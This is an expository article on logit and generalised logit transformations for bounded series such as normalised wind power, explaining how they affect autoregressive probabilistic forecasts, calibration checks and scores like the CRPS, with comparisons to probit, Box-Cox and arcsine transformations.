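# Logit-type transformations for bounded series such as wind power, and their effect on probabilistic forecasts

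## Wind power as a bounded series, and what a probabilistic forecast of it is

A logit-type transformation is a formula that stretches a quantity with a lower and an upper limit over the whole number line. Wind power forecasters use such transformations because a wind farm's output cannot fall below zero or rise above what its turbines can deliver, while the simplest statistical models assume a normal (Gaussian) distribution, which has no limits. The forecaster transforms past output, fits a simple model to the transformed values and maps the forecast back to the original scale. Unemployment rates, solar plant output and outcome scores in medicine also have lower and upper limits.

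### From wind speed to a number between 0 and 1

The turbine sets the limits of wind power. Its power curve, the relation between wind speed and power output, has roughly the same S shape for every manufacturer. Pinson (2013), in *Wind Energy*, uses the example of the Vestas V44, a 600-kilowatt turbine at the Klim wind farm in western Denmark. Below 4 metres per second, the cut-in speed, it produces nothing. Output then climbs steeply until the turbine reaches full power at 16 metres per second, the rated speed. Stronger wind adds almost nothing, and at 25 metres per second, the cut-off speed, the turbine shuts down for safety, so a storm can take it from full output to none. The V44 is an old model, and newer turbines start at 2 to 4 metres per second and reach full power at 12 to 15. Some keep running in winds of up to 34 metres per second.

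Power varies more at a given wind speed for a whole farm than for a single turbine. The 35 turbines at Klim, which have a joint capacity of 21 megawatts, face different winds at any moment because some stand in the wake of others and because hills and trees disturb the flow. In hourly measurements from the first half of 2002, Pinson found that the farm produced anything from 0 to 7 megawatts in a wind of 5 metres per second, and from 6 to 15 megawatts at 10 metres per second. Measurement error accounts for some of this scatter, but he attributes most of it to other weather variables, such as wind direction and air density. Even an exact forecast of wind speed would therefore leave the farm's power uncertain.

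Dividing output by capacity gives normalised wind power, written x, which lies between 0 and 1. The 6 to 15 megawatts at Klim become 0.29 to 0.71, and the forecaster can compare Klim with a farm ten times its size. But nominal capacity is not always the true upper limit. *Forecasting offshore wind energy* (Pierrot, 2023) reports that peak output can differ from it by 10 to 20%, and that a grid operator may order a farm to reduce its output, which lowers the effective limit.

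Because the curve is S-shaped, a small change in wind changes x a lot in the steep middle but hardly changes it on the flat parts, and many readings are exactly 0 or 1. The uncertainty of the next value therefore depends on the current value, and a Gaussian model with constant variance cannot reproduce this dependence.

### The next minutes and hours

Traders, wind farm control systems and transmission system operators all need forecasts over very short horizons, according to Pinson (2010) in *On probabilistic forecasting of wind power time-series*. Traders need them because markets now close nearer to the time of delivery, and control systems because they work in steps of a few minutes. Transmission system operators must balance supply and demand, and need forecasts up to 15 minutes ahead to manage their reserves. In Denmark, the operator's forecasts have a five-minute resolution and are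 updated every few minutes, according to Tawn and Browell (2022) in *A review of very short-term wind and solar power forecasting*. The need is greater for offshore farms because they pack a lot of capacity into a small area, so a single gust front reaches most of it at about the same time.

Recent output is the best guide to future output over such horizons. A numerical weather forecast is already some hours old when it arrives, because observations have to be collected from around the world and the model's starting state fitted to them before it can run. Tawn and Browell add that converting forecast weather into power introduces an error larger than the natural variation in power over a few minutes. AI weather models have sharply cut the computing time but not the wait for observations, so Shen, Browell and Castro-Camilo (2025), in *Adaptive Bayesian Very Short-Term Wind Power Forecasting*,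 expect statistical methods to stay ahead for horizons of minutes to a few hours.

Sources differ slightly on the forecast horizon beyond which weather models become the main tool. Shen and colleagues put it at roughly six hours, Pinson's 2010 report puts it at six to eight, and *The Need for Short-Range Forecasts* puts it at three to six.

The simplest forecast of all is persistence: the next value will equal the latest one. An autoregressive (AR) model is one step up. It writes the next value as a weighted sum of the p most recent values, plus a constant and a random error:

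xₜ = θ₀ + θ₁xₜ₋₁ + θ₂xₜ₋₂ + … + θₚxₜ₋ₚ + error

Suppose a farm's last three readings, from oldest to newest, were 0.40, 0.40 and 0.50. Persistence gives a forecast of 0.50. An AR model with p = 3, a constant of 0.02, and weights of 1.3, −0.4 and 0.05 from the newest reading to the oldest gives 0.02 + 1.3 × 0.50 − 0.4 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.53. These weights are invented; in practice the forecaster estimates them from past data, usually by least squares. The model carries part of the latest rise forward, and over longer horizons its forecast drifts back towards the long-run mean, here 0.40. Persistence is the special case in which the newest value has weight 1 and the constant and other weights are zero. In the transformation method, the forecaster applies the same equation to the transformed series y instead of x.

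Persistence is simple but hard to beat over ten minutes. At Horns Rev, a 160-megawatt offshore farm in Denmark, Pinson found that it missed the next ten-minute average by only about 2.5% of capacity. His more advanced models improved on its point forecasts by at most 5%, and the larger gains come from describing the uncertainty.

### A forecast as a distribution

A predictive distribution assigns a probability to every range of future values, so it conveys the uncertainty that a single forecast such as 0.53 leaves out. One can write it as a distribution function F, where F(z) is the probability that the outcome will be z or less, or as a density f, the slope of F.

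Quantiles and prediction intervals are computed from F. The 5% quantile is the value that the outcome should fall below 5% of the time. A central 90% prediction interval runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile. If the AR forecast above has a normal error with a standard deviation of 0.08, the predictive distribution is normal with mean 0.53, and its 90% interval runs from 0.40 to 0.66.

Probabilistic forecasts are useful because, as Pinson notes, the best choice in a large class of decisions is a quantile of the predictive distribution. Suppose a trader must promise an amount of power in advance and loses three times as much on each megawatt-hour short as on each one left over. The trader minimizes the expected loss by promising the 25% quantile, where the one-in-four chance of a shortfall times its triple cost equals the three-in-four chance of a surplus times its single cost. In the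 example, this quantile is 0.48 of capacity. Bidding the central forecast of 0.53 would be too high, and the trader could not tell by how much without the distribution.

A forecaster can turn persistence into a distribution too, by adding its recent errors to the latest value. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, did this with the 19 most recent errors to forecast wind speed two hours ahead at the Stateline wind energy centre, on the border of Oregon and Washington. Three errors are enough for the toy series. If the reading before the three given above was 0.50, the series is 0.50, 0.40, 0.40, 0.50, and the persistence errors are −0.10, 0 and +0.10. Adding these to the latest value gives a forecast with three equally likely outcomes: 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60.

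### Calibration and sharpness

A probabilistic forecast is a distribution but the outcome is one number, so it takes a long run of forecasts and outcomes, not a single outcome, to show whether the forecasts are right. Gneiting and colleagues judge such a run by its calibration and sharpness. Calibration, also called reliability, is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so 90% intervals should contain about 90% of the outcomes. Sharpness is how narrow the predictive distributions are, and it depends only on the forecasts. They recommend aiming for the sharpest forecasts that are still calibrated.

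Across 5,136 forecasts at Stateline from May to November 2003, the 50% intervals from persistence contained 50.9% of the outcomes. The intervals from an AR model with a Gaussian distribution contained 55.6%, so they were somewhat too wide.

The probability integral transform, or PIT, tests the whole predictive distribution, whereas counting outcomes inside one interval tests only one pair of quantiles. The PIT value of a forecast is F(x), its predictive distribution function F evaluated at the observed value x. In the normal example, an outcome of 0.55 has a PIT value of 0.60 because the forecast gave a 60% probability to values at or below 0.55. If the forecasts are calibrated and F is continuous, the PIT values are uniform between 0 and 1, so one outcome in ten falls in the lowest tenth of its predictive distribution, one in ten in the next tenth, and so on.

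Forecasters check this with a histogram of the PIT values, usually in 10 or 20 bins. They hope for a flat histogram. A hump in the middle means the distributions were too wide, because outcomes often fell near their centres. A U shape often means they were too narrow. A triangle suggests bias, with outcomes persistently higher or lower than forecast.

The reliability diagram shows the same information in cumulative form. The horizontal axis gives the nominal levels of the quantiles (5%, 10% and so on), and the vertical axis gives the share of outcomes that fell at or below each quantile. Calibrated forecasts follow the diagonal. When the distributions are too wide, the curve bends into an S, below the diagonal on the left and above it on the right. The 90% quantile is then too high, so perhaps 95% of outcomes fall below it, and the 10% quantile is too low.

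A forecast can have a flat PIT histogram without being a good forecast, as Gneiting and colleagues showed with a simulation. In each of 10,000 rounds, they drew a mean from a standard normal distribution, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with that mean and a variance of 1. One forecaster knew the mean each time. The other always issued the long-run distribution of outcomes, which has a variance of 2. Both had flat PIT histograms, and their 90% intervals contained 90.0% and 90.7% of the outcomes, respectively. But the informed forecaster's intervals were 3.29 wide on average, compared with 4.65 for the other forecaster. Similarly, a wind power forecaster who issues the same yearly distribution every ten minutes can pass the calibration test without giving the grid operator any information specific to the next ten minutes.

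### Two scores

Ranking forecasts requires a single number that covers both calibration and sharpness. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to each pair of forecast and outcome, and the forecaster averages these penalties over many pairs. The rule should also be strictly proper, which Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define as giving a forecaster the best expected score only for issuing the distribution from which the outcome comes. Changing that forecast to look more confident or more cautious therefore worsens the expected score.

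The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the usual choice for wind power:

CRPS(F, x) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{z ≥ x})² dz

Here x is the outcome, and 1{z ≥ x} is 0 when z is below x and 1 otherwise. This step function is the distribution function of a perfect forecast. The score integrates the squared difference between the forecast's distribution function and that of a perfect forecast, so lower scores are better.

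The sum is easy to do by hand for the three-valued persistence forecast. Its distribution function is 0 below 0.40, one third from 0.40 to 0.50, two thirds from 0.50 to 0.60, and 1 from 0.60 on. Let the outcome be 0.55.

| Range of z | F(z) | Perfect forecast | Squared gap | Width | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 to 0.50 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/9 | 0.10 | 0.0111 |
| 0.50 to 0.55 | 2/3 | 0 | 4/9 | 0.05 | 0.0222 |
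| 0.55 to 0.60 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/9 | 0.05 | 0.0056 |

Outside these ranges the gap is zero, and the CRPS is 0.039. An equivalent formula gives the same answer:

CRPS(F, x) = E|X − x| − ½ E|X − X′|

where X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the average distance from the forecast to the outcome, here 0.083. The second is half the average distance between two draws, here 0.044, and it offsets the part of the first term that comes from the forecast's own spread. If the forecast is a single number the second term vanishes, and the CRPS is simply the absolute error. Plain persistence, with its 0.50, would have scored 0.05. The CRPS has the units of the series, so for normalised power 0.039 means 3.9% of capacity.

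The logarithmic score uses only the density at the value that occurred:

LogS(f, x) = −ln f(x)

The logarithmic score is also proper, but it penalises outcomes far from the forecast much more heavily. For the normal forecast centred on 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.08, an outcome of 0.55 gives a CRPS of 0.021 and a logarithmic score of −1.58 (negative because the density there is greater than 1). An outcome of 0.85, four standard deviations from the centre, gives a CRPS of 0.275 and a logarithmic score of 6.39. Far from the centre, the CRPS grows in proportion to the error, while the logarithmic score of a normal forecast grows with its square. If the forecast gave the outcome a density of zero, the logarithmic score is infinite, and so is the average over a whole year. This is partly why Pierrot chose the CRPS for forecasts whose upper limit changes over time, since an outcome can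 then land above the limit. The logarithmic score also needs a density, which the three-valued forecast does not have, and its value depends on the scale used to measure the series.

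## Why a Gaussian model on the raw scale fails

The normal forecast in the examples above, with mean 0.53 and standard deviation 0.08, lies about six standard deviations from either bound, so the bounds hardly matter to it. But wind farms often produce close to nothing or close to their capacity. The case against a Gaussian model for x rests on four claims:

1. A Gaussian forecast gives probability to values that cannot occur.
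2. The spread of the forecast errors depends on the level of output.
3. Near a bound, the errors are skewed towards the middle of the range.
4. A single constant variance is too wide near the bounds and too narrow in the middle.

They need separate checks, because a remedy for one can leave the others untouched.

### Probability on impossible values

A normal forecast with mean 0.95 and standard deviation 0.05 puts about 16% of its probability above the upper bound of 1, which is one standard deviation above the mean. The central 90% interval runs from 0.87 to 1.03, and every quantile above the 84% level exceeds what the farm can produce. No outcome can have a PIT value above 0.84, so a run of such forecasts cannot be calibrated.

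How much this misplaced probability matters depends on the score. Removing the 16% and scaling up the density over the possible values would improve the logarithmic score by 0.17, whatever the outcome. Moving the 16% onto the bound would improve the CRPS by only 0.0004, or 0.04% of capacity, because most of it lies just above 1.

In *Ensemble-based Probabilistic Forecasting at Horns Rev*, Pinson and Madsen (2009) converted 75 alternative weather forecasts, for up to 43 hours ahead, into power forecasts, placed a Gaussian curve around each and averaged the curves. Nothing kept the averaged distribution between 0 and 1, but it seldom gave any probability to impossible values, and then very little. They did not correct this and saw no significant effect on reliability. However, they had made their Gaussian curves narrower near the bounds, which a model with constant variance cannot do. The upper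 quantiles were also slightly too low, apparently systematically, and they suspected that the Gaussian shape was the cause.

### Spread that depends on the level

The power curve explains why the spread changes. Let w be the wind speed, and approximate the curve by a logistic function:

x = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w − c)/s))

Here c is the wind speed that gives half of full output, and s sets how gradually the curve rises. Its slope is

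dx/dw = x(1 − x)/s

A small error in wind speed produces an error in power of about the same size times the slope. If the wind-speed error has the same standard deviation d at every speed, then

sd(x) ≈ (d/s) · x(1 − x)

With c = 10 and s = 1.5 metres per second, the curve rises from 2% of capacity at 4 metres per second to 98% at 16, roughly like the turbines at Klim. A wind-speed error of 1 metre per second gives a standard deviation of 0.167 at x = 0.5, about five times the 0.032 at x = 0.05 or 0.95.

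Real power curves often bend differently at the two ends. Pinson therefore uses a more general relation, in which m is the forecast mean of x and α a scale factor:

sd(x) = α · m^ν · (1 − m^ν)

With the shape parameter ν = 1, this is the logistic result, where the spread is largest at 50% of capacity. Raising ν to 2 moves that maximum to 71%.

The bounds limit the spread of any series between 0 and 1, even one without a power curve. Any x in this range satisfies x² ≤ x, so if the mean of x is m, the mean of x² is at most m, and the variance is at most m − m² = m(1 − m). The standard deviation therefore cannot exceed 0.50 when the mean is 0.5, or 0.22 when the mean is 0.05, and it must shrink to zero as the mean approaches a bound. Forecasts a few minutes ahead usually have a spread far below this limit, so for them the slope of the power curve matters more.

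Measurements agree with the derivation. According to Pinson, both Lange (2005) and Pinson's doctoral thesis (2006) found that the standard deviation of wind power forecast errors depended on the forecast level, regardless of the horizon or forecasting model. *An effective method for modeling wind power forecast uncertainty* (Mauch, Apt and colleagues, 2013) reports that Lange also passed wind-speed errors through the power curve and obtained power errors with a more sharply peaked distribution.

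Pinson and Madsen built the dependence into their Gaussian curves by setting the standard deviation to τ₀ + τ₁m(1 − m), where m is the power forecast at the centre of the curve. They chose starting values of 0.1 for τ₀ and 0.7 for τ₁ from experience, then updated them from the data. The starting values give a standard deviation of 0.275 at half output and 0.133 at 5% of capacity, a ratio of about two instead of five. The ratio is smaller because τ₀ sets a minimum width. The slope formula has no minimum because it assumes small wind errors, so it gives no spread at zero output even though the wind may still pick up.

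Bludszuweit, Dominguez-Navarro and Llombart (2008) provide less direct evidence in *Statistical Analysis of Wind Power Forecast Error*. They simulated persistence forecasts for two wind farms from a year of measurements and examined the kurtosis of the errors, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are. They found values from 3, the kurtosis of a Gaussian, to more than 10. They proposed a method based on the beta distribution, which is confined to the range from 0 to 1.

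If the spread of the errors varies with the level, the pooled errors have heavy tails even when the errors at each level are Gaussian. Suppose half of all errors come from a normal distribution with the standard deviation of 0.167 computed above, and half from one with the standard deviation of 0.032. The pooled errors then have a kurtosis of 5.6, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. Sudden changes in the weather could also produce heavy tails, so heavy tails alone do not show that the level is the cause.

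Storms are an exception to the pattern, because near the cut-off speed output is high but very uncertain. Pinson and Kariniotakis (2010), in *Conditional prediction intervals of wind power generation*, designed a separate category for the risk of a shutdown but left it out of their test at Klim because more than two years of data contained only 14 cut-offs. A model that uses only past output cannot distinguish a steady strong wind from an impending shutdown, since x is close to 1 in both cases.

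### Errors skewed towards the middle

The same logistic curve turns symmetric wind errors into asymmetric power errors. If the wind is 2 metres per second weaker or stronger than forecast, output changes as follows:

| Forecast x | Weaker wind | Stronger wind |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.01 (−0.04) | 0.17 (+0.12) |
| 0.50 | 0.21 (−0.29) | 0.79 (+0.29) |
| 0.95 | 0.83 (−0.12) | 0.99 (+0.04) |

Near a bound, the power curve is flatter towards the bound and steeper away from it. The outcomes therefore have a long tail towards the middle of the range, which a symmetric distribution cannot reproduce.

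Mauch and colleagues found this pattern across the whole Texas grid when they compared day-ahead forecasts with hourly output for 2009 and 2010. Output had a long tail above forecasts of 5 to 6% of capacity and below forecasts of 80 to 81%. Lange had also found skewed errors at both ends and symmetric ones near the centre.

Orders to reduce output could create a false tail of low outputs when forecasts were high. The Texas operator had curtailed an estimated 17% of wind generation in 2009 and 10% in 2010, so Mauch and colleagues used estimates of what the farms would have produced without such orders. These estimates are imperfect because it is uncertain how well the farms followed the orders.

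The Texas data also showed bias, which is different from skewness. The average error over all forecasts was only 0.7% of capacity, but low forecasts were too low on average and high forecasts too high. Mauch and colleagues corrected this bias by shifting each forecast, but the variance of the errors fell only from 0.020 to 0.019, and the distribution of the pooled errors was still skewed.

### One variance for every level

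A constant variance is too large at some levels and too small at others. Suppose a farm spends half its time at x = 0.05, where the error standard deviation is 0.032, and half at x = 0.5, where it is 0.167. A single variance fitted to all the errors gives a standard deviation of 0.12, so the 90% interval extends 0.20 on either side of the forecast. If the errors at each level are normal, this interval contains practically every outcome at x = 0.05 but only 76% of outcomes at x = 0.5.

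Coverage over the whole year is 88%, so a forecaster who checked only this figure would see almost nothing wrong. But the grid operator would hold too little reserve when output could change most and too much when it could hardly change.

A normal distribution can put a substantial share of its probability on impossible values. The Texas errors have a variance of 0.020, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.14, so a single normal distribution centred on a forecast of 0.05 would put 36% of its probability below zero.

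Re-estimating the variance from recent errors does not remove the problem. Pinson and Kariniotakis describe a calm spell during which all forecasts are low and all errors small. When the forecast then rises to the middle of the range, intervals based on those errors are too narrow. The variance estimate adjusts only after the wind has changed, and after a windy spell the intervals are likely to be too wide.

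To remedy this at Klim, they divided the range of forecast power into five equal parts, kept the latest 300 errors for each part, and blended the samples where the parts meet. They also considered other weather variables but found no significant influence on the uncertainty beyond that of the forecast level. Over 16,937 series of forecasts from each of three forecasting systems, the share of outcomes below each quantile differed from its nominal level by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points on average. This agreement is close, but averaging over all levels can hide errors that cancel, as at the farm with 88% coverage.

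### Where the problem is mild

A Gaussian model on the raw scale can work well for a series that stays far from its bounds. If x moves only between 0.4 and 0.6, the factor x(1 − x) stays between 0.24 and 0.25, so the spread is almost constant and the skewness slight. The distance needed depends on the size of the forecast errors. If next month's forecast for an unemployment rate of 5% has a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, zero is 25 standard deviations away. In a forecast ten years ahead, the errors could be large enough for the bound at zero to matter.

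Combining the output of many wind farms also reduces the problem, because the farms seldom all stand still or all run at full power. In *Approaches for multi-step density forecasts with application to aggregated wind power*, Lau and McSharry (2010) studied 64 Irish farms whose combined output, recorded every 15 minutes for almost six months, never reached exactly 0 or 1. Mauch and colleagues found that output in the American Midwest grid, which covers a still larger area, rarely reached even 80% of capacity, so the upper bound had little effect.

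Some grid studies assume normal errors for the total because the sum of many contributions tends towards a normal distribution. That argument requires the contributions to be largely independent, but one weather system can cover many farms. When the forecast for a whole grid is close to zero, the forecast for nearly every farm must also be close to zero, so their errors are skewed in the same direction. The Texas errors were skewed at both ends despite the size of the grid.

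The Irish total was not Gaussian either. Its distribution had a sharper peak than a normal one and a long right tail, whereas a stable AR model with Gaussian errors implies that values are normally distributed in the long run. The quarter-hourly changes also came in clusters of high and low variability. Lau and McSharry saw fewer such clusters after a logit transformation, but some remained. The level of output therefore accounts for only part of the changing variance, and a transformation that depends on the level alone cannot remove the rest.

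### Is it enough to cut off the impossible part?

Cutting off a Gaussian model's forecasts at 0 and 1 partly fixes their problems. Truncation rescales the part of the distribution that remains between the bounds, while censoring moves the probability beyond each bound onto that bound as a point mass. Both methods remove all impossible values, make forecasts near a bound somewhat narrower, and skew them in the right direction.

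Truncating or censoring the Gaussian still leaves its variance wrong. At the farm modelled earlier with a single standard deviation of 0.12, the true standard deviation is 0.032 when the forecast is 0.05. About 34% of the Gaussian's probability then lies below zero. Truncation reduces the standard deviation to 0.082 and raises the mean from 0.05 to 0.12. Censoring reduces the standard deviation to 0.086 and assigns a 34% chance to exactly zero output. Either way, the forecast is still more than two and a half times too wide. In the middle of the range, truncation and censoring change almost nothing, and the 90% interval still contains only 76% of the outcomes. Pinson's Gaussian benchmark at Horns Rev, which was already censored, was also too wide on average.

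A better repair is to let the variance depend on the level before cutting the Gaussian off at the bounds. This removes the impossible values and most of the error in the spread, but forecast errors are still skewed at levels where the cut has little effect. On the logistic curve above, with a wind-speed error of 1 metre per second, the standard deviation at x = 0.2 is 0.107, so only 3% of the Gaussian lies below zero and cutting barely changes its shape. Yet a wind 2 metres per second stronger than forecast raises output by 0.29, while one 2 metres per second weaker lowers it by 0.14. A single Gaussian fitted to past output can't reproduce this asymmetry, because it remains almost symmetric when so little of it is cut off. Pinson and Madsen could reproduce such asymmetry because they averaged 75 Gaussian curves with different centres and widths.

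## The logit and the generalised logit

The bends in the power curve cause both the uneven spread and the skewness, so a transformation that straightens the curve would remove both. The logit does this when the bends at the two ends are symmetric, and the generalised logit allows them to differ.

### The logit and its inverse

The logit of normalised power is

y = ln(x/(1 − x))

The ratio x/(1 − x) is the odds, which for a wind farm is the power produced divided by the unused capacity. A farm at 80% of capacity has odds of 4, and one at 20% has odds of 1/4. As x goes from 0 to 1, the odds go from zero to infinity, and their logarithm, the logit, covers the whole real line. The logit is 0 at half of capacity, and the logits of x and 1 − x differ only in sign.

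The inverse is the logistic function:

x = 1/(1 + e^(−y))

It gives a value between 0 and 1 whatever y is, so a forecast made for y cannot turn into an impossible output.

Writing the logit as ln x − ln(1 − x) makes its derivative easy to find:

dy/dx = 1/x + 1/(1 − x) = 1/(x(1 − x))

The logit stretches the scale near the bounds. Its derivative is 4 at half output, 21 at 5% or 95% of capacity and 101 at 1% or 99%. A rise in output from 0.001 to 0.002 changes y about as much as a rise from 0.50 to 0.67. A meter error of 0.1% of capacity is therefore harmless in the middle of the range but can dominate the transformed series in a calm spell. The logit is infinite at exactly 0 or 1, so those readings need separate treatment.

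In the AR example from earlier, the logit prevents a negative forecast when output is near zero. Let a farm's last three readings be 0.25, 0.25 and 0.05. On the raw scale, the weights used before give 0.02 + 1.3 × 0.05 − 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.05 × 0.25 = −0.0025. The logits of the readings are −1.10, −1.10 and −2.94. The same weights, with a constant of −0.02 that keeps the long-run level at 0.40, give −3.46, which the inverse turns into 0.03. In *Adaptive Generalized Logit-Normal Distributions for Wind Power Short-Term Forecasting*, Pierrot and Pinson (2020) found that their Gaussian AR model for Anholt, an offshore wind farm in Denmark, sometimes predicted output below 0 or above 1, and they had to cut those predictions off at the bounds.

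A series with other limits needs only a rescaled version. *ARIMA_PLUS* (2025) describes a forecasting system in Google's BigQuery database that lets users set a lower limit a and an upper limit b. The system then uses

y = ln((x − a)/(b − x)), with the inverse x = a + (b − a)/(1 + e^(−y))

If only one of the limits is finite, it uses a logarithm instead, for instance to keep forecasts of product demand above zero.

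The choice of b matters most for a farm that often runs close to its limit. If a grid operator has restricted a farm to 80% of capacity, an output of 0.76 has a logit of 2.94 with b = 0.8, but only 1.15 with b = 1. With b = 1, the model would treat the output as if it had plenty of room to rise. For the Irish total, which never reached full capacity, Lau and McSharry found that the figure they divided the output by made little difference to the forecasts, as long as it was at least the total capacity.

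### Why the logit evens out the spread

A first-order expansion shows what the logit does to the spread. Close to a forecast m, the transformation is nearly a straight line:

y(x) ≈ y(m) + (x − m)/(m(1 − m))

The standard deviation of y is therefore roughly that of x divided by m(1 − m). If the standard deviation of x is k · m(1 − m), the two factors cancel:

sd(y) ≈ k · m(1 − m)/(m(1 − m)) = k

The spread of y is then the same at every level of output. Statisticians call such a transformation variance-stabilising and the calculation the delta method. In the earlier example, the standard deviations of 0.167 at 50% of capacity and 0.032 at 5% both become about 0.67.

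For a logistic power curve there is no need to approximate. Substituting x = 1/(1 + exp(−(w − c)/s)) into the logit gives

y = (w − c)/s

The logit of power is a linear function of wind speed. With s = 1.5, a wind 2 metres per second stronger or weaker than forecast raises or lowers y by 1.33, whether the farm is nearly idle, at half output or nearly at full power. The logit therefore removes the skewness as well as the uneven spread, which the first-order expansion alone would not show. If the wind-speed errors are normal with constant variance, so are the errors of y.

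That last condition depends on the weather, so a transformation of power cannot guarantee it. If strong winds are harder to forecast than weak ones, the errors of y will still grow with output. Real power curves also differ from the logistic curve, because a turbine stops producing power in weak wind, while the logistic curve only gradually approaches zero.

The logit can also correct too much. Pinson and Madsen's formula for the spread at Horns Rev, τ₀ + τ₁m(1 − m), does not fall to zero at the bounds. Dividing it by m(1 − m) gives

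sd(y) ≈ τ₁ + τ₀/(m(1 − m))

With their starting values of 0.1 for τ₀ and 0.7 for τ₁, the spread on the logit scale is 1.1 at half output and 2.8 at 5% of capacity. The first-order expansion is crude for spreads this large, but it clearly shows that errors on the logit scale would now be widest near the bounds. Their forecasts reached far enough ahead for the wind to pick up after a calm. Over ten minutes the wind has less time to change, so τ₀ should be much smaller and the logit should fit better. Pinson likewise relies on the expansion only for horizons of a few minutes to a few hours, over which the variance stays small.

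### From frequency curves to unemployment and wind

The statistician Joseph Berkson coined the word "logit" in 1944, but the idea of using the transformation to obtain a normal variable goes back to Johnson (1949), in *Systems of Frequency Curves Generated by Methods of Translation*. According to van Dorp and Jones (2020), in *The Johnson System of Frequency Curves*, that paper summarised Johnson's thesis. Johnson looked for functions that turn a variable x into a standard normal variable z, so that each function, with a few adjustable parameters, generates a whole family of distributions for x. One of his three families uses the logarithm and suits variables with a single limit. Another, which he labelled S_B, suits variables with two. For a variable between 0 and 1, it has

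z = γ + δ ln(x/(1 − x))

This is the logit-normal distribution in another notation, with δ = 1/σ and γ = −μ/σ. The B stands for "bounded", as Pierrot explains.

Several applications had already used the logistic-normal distribution implicitly when Aitchison and Shen (1980) gave it what they called a formal identity in *Logistic-Normal Distributions*. They worked with several proportions that add up to 1, such as the shares of different minerals in a rock. A single proportion is the simplest case.

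The logit entered time-series analysis through economics seven years later, when Wallis (1987), in *Time Series Analysis of Bounded Economic Variables*, proposed it for series with known limits and applied it to two unemployment rates. Economists often took logarithms of such series, so Wallis compared the two transformations using a likelihood-ratio criterion, which favoured the logit only marginally.

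One would expect a narrow margin at ordinary levels of unemployment. When the rate rises from 5% to 10%, its logarithm rises by 0.69 and its logit by 0.75. The two differ only by the factor 1 − x, which hardly changes over that range.

Wallis also argued for the logit, regardless of fit, because changing from the unemployment rate to the employment rate only reverses its sign, so both series lead to the same model. Logarithms lack this symmetry. The logarithm of unemployment stretches a small change at 5% twice as much as one at 10%, whereas the logarithm of employment stretches both almost equally. An economist who uses logarithms could therefore get different forecasts from the same data, depending on which rate the statistical office publishes.

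Lau and McSharry note that Bremnes (2006) had already used the logit for wind power. In their Irish data, the transformed values were close to normally distributed.

### Logarithm, square root, Box-Cox, probit and arcsine

By the delta method, a smooth increasing transformation makes the spread constant when the spread of the original series at each level is proportional to the reciprocal of the transformation's derivative there. The table lists this pattern for the common transformations, and its last two columns give the implied spread near the bounds as a multiple of the spread at half output. Φ and φ are the standard normal distribution function and density.

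| Transformation | Formula | Range of y | Spread of x that becomes constant | At x = 0.05 | At x = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | x | 0 to 1 | the same everywhere | 1 | 1 |
| Logarithm | ln x | −∞ to 0 | x | 0.10 | 1.90 |
| Square root | √x | 0 to 1 | √x | 0.32 | 1.38 |
| Arcsine | arcsin √x | 0 to π/2 | √(x(1 − x)) | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Probit | Φ⁻¹(x) | −∞ to ∞ | φ(Φ⁻¹(x)) | 0.26 | 0.26 |
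| Logit | ln(x/(1 − x)) | −∞ to ∞ | x(1 − x) | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The logarithm and the square root are common transformations for wind speed, which has no practical upper limit. For wind power, they address only the lower limit. Both imply that the spread keeps growing up to full output, although it shrinks near full output, and both leave y with an upper limit that a Gaussian forecast can exceed. When Lau and McSharry tried them on the Irish total, neither made the distribution close to normal.

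The Box-Cox family contains both the logarithm and the square root. Its formula is (x^λ − 1)/λ, which becomes ln x at λ = 0 and the square root, apart from a shift and a change of scale, at λ = 1/2. (Pinson writes ν for λ, but that letter has another meaning here.) The transformation makes the spread constant if the original spread is proportional to x^(1−λ). Depending on λ, x^(1−λ) rises with x, stays level or falls, but it can't rise and then fall, so no value of λ suits a series that is most uncertain in the middle of its range.

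The probit covers the whole real line and treats both ends alike. It would turn power into a linear function of wind speed if the power curve had the shape of a normal distribution function. In the middle of the range it is almost a rescaled logit, but it stretches values near the bounds less. Multiplying the probit by 1.6 gives it the same slope as the logit at half output, and an output of 0.999 then has a scaled probit of 4.9 and a logit of 6.9. The probit therefore suits a farm whose errors shrink a little less towards the bounds than the logit implies. Telling the two apart requires many readings close to 0 or 1, where rounding has the most effect.

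The arcsine transformation comes from the analysis of counts. If each of n bats survives with probability p, the proportion of survivors has variance p(1 − p)/n. The derivative of arcsin √x is 1/(2√(x(1 − x))), so the transformed proportion has a variance of about 1/(4n) for any p, although the approximation is poor when p is close to 0 or 1.

Ecologists long used the arcsine transformation for all kinds of proportions. *The arcsine is asinine* (Warton and Hui, 2011) reviews a sample of articles from *Ecology* in 2008 and 2009. Of the 51 that analysed proportions, 20 used the arcsine and one fitted a linear model to logits. Warton and Hui argue that the arcsine has no special justification for proportions that do not come from counts, because their variance need not be p(1 − p)/n. They add that coefficients on the arcsine scale are hard to interpret, whereas a coefficient of 1.71 on the logit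 scale means that the odds are multiplied by e^1.71, or about 5.5, for each unit increase in the predictor.

Warton and Hui's most telling objection to the arcsine transformation is that it can reverse the direction of a model's predictions. The arcsine takes values only from 0 to π/2, but a linear model can predict a y outside that range, where the inverse, sin²(y), rises as y falls below 0 and falls as y rises above π/2. Their example uses data on the share of leaf area that plants lose while their leaves expand. Losses rose with expansion time, and the fitted slope was positive. Yet the arcsine model predicted the same loss, 0.42%, for leaves that took 19 days to expand and for leaves that took 5.35 days, and higher losses for leaves that expanded even faster. The untransformed model predicted a loss of −1.3% at 19 days. The logit model predicted 0.005% at 5.35 days and 0.76% at 19. In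 a wind power forecast, a y of −0.2 on the arcsine scale, which ought to mean no output, would map back to 4% of capacity.

Methods Blog's *Stuck between Zero and One* (2019) accepts the verdict that the logit is the better option. A reply, *Is the ArcSine transformation so asinine in the end?*, objects that the logit does not stabilise the variance of proportions and exaggerates the differences between levels. This is correct for counted proportions. The delta method gives their logit a variance of 1/(np(1 − p)), which is more than five times as large at p = 0.05 as at p = 0.5.

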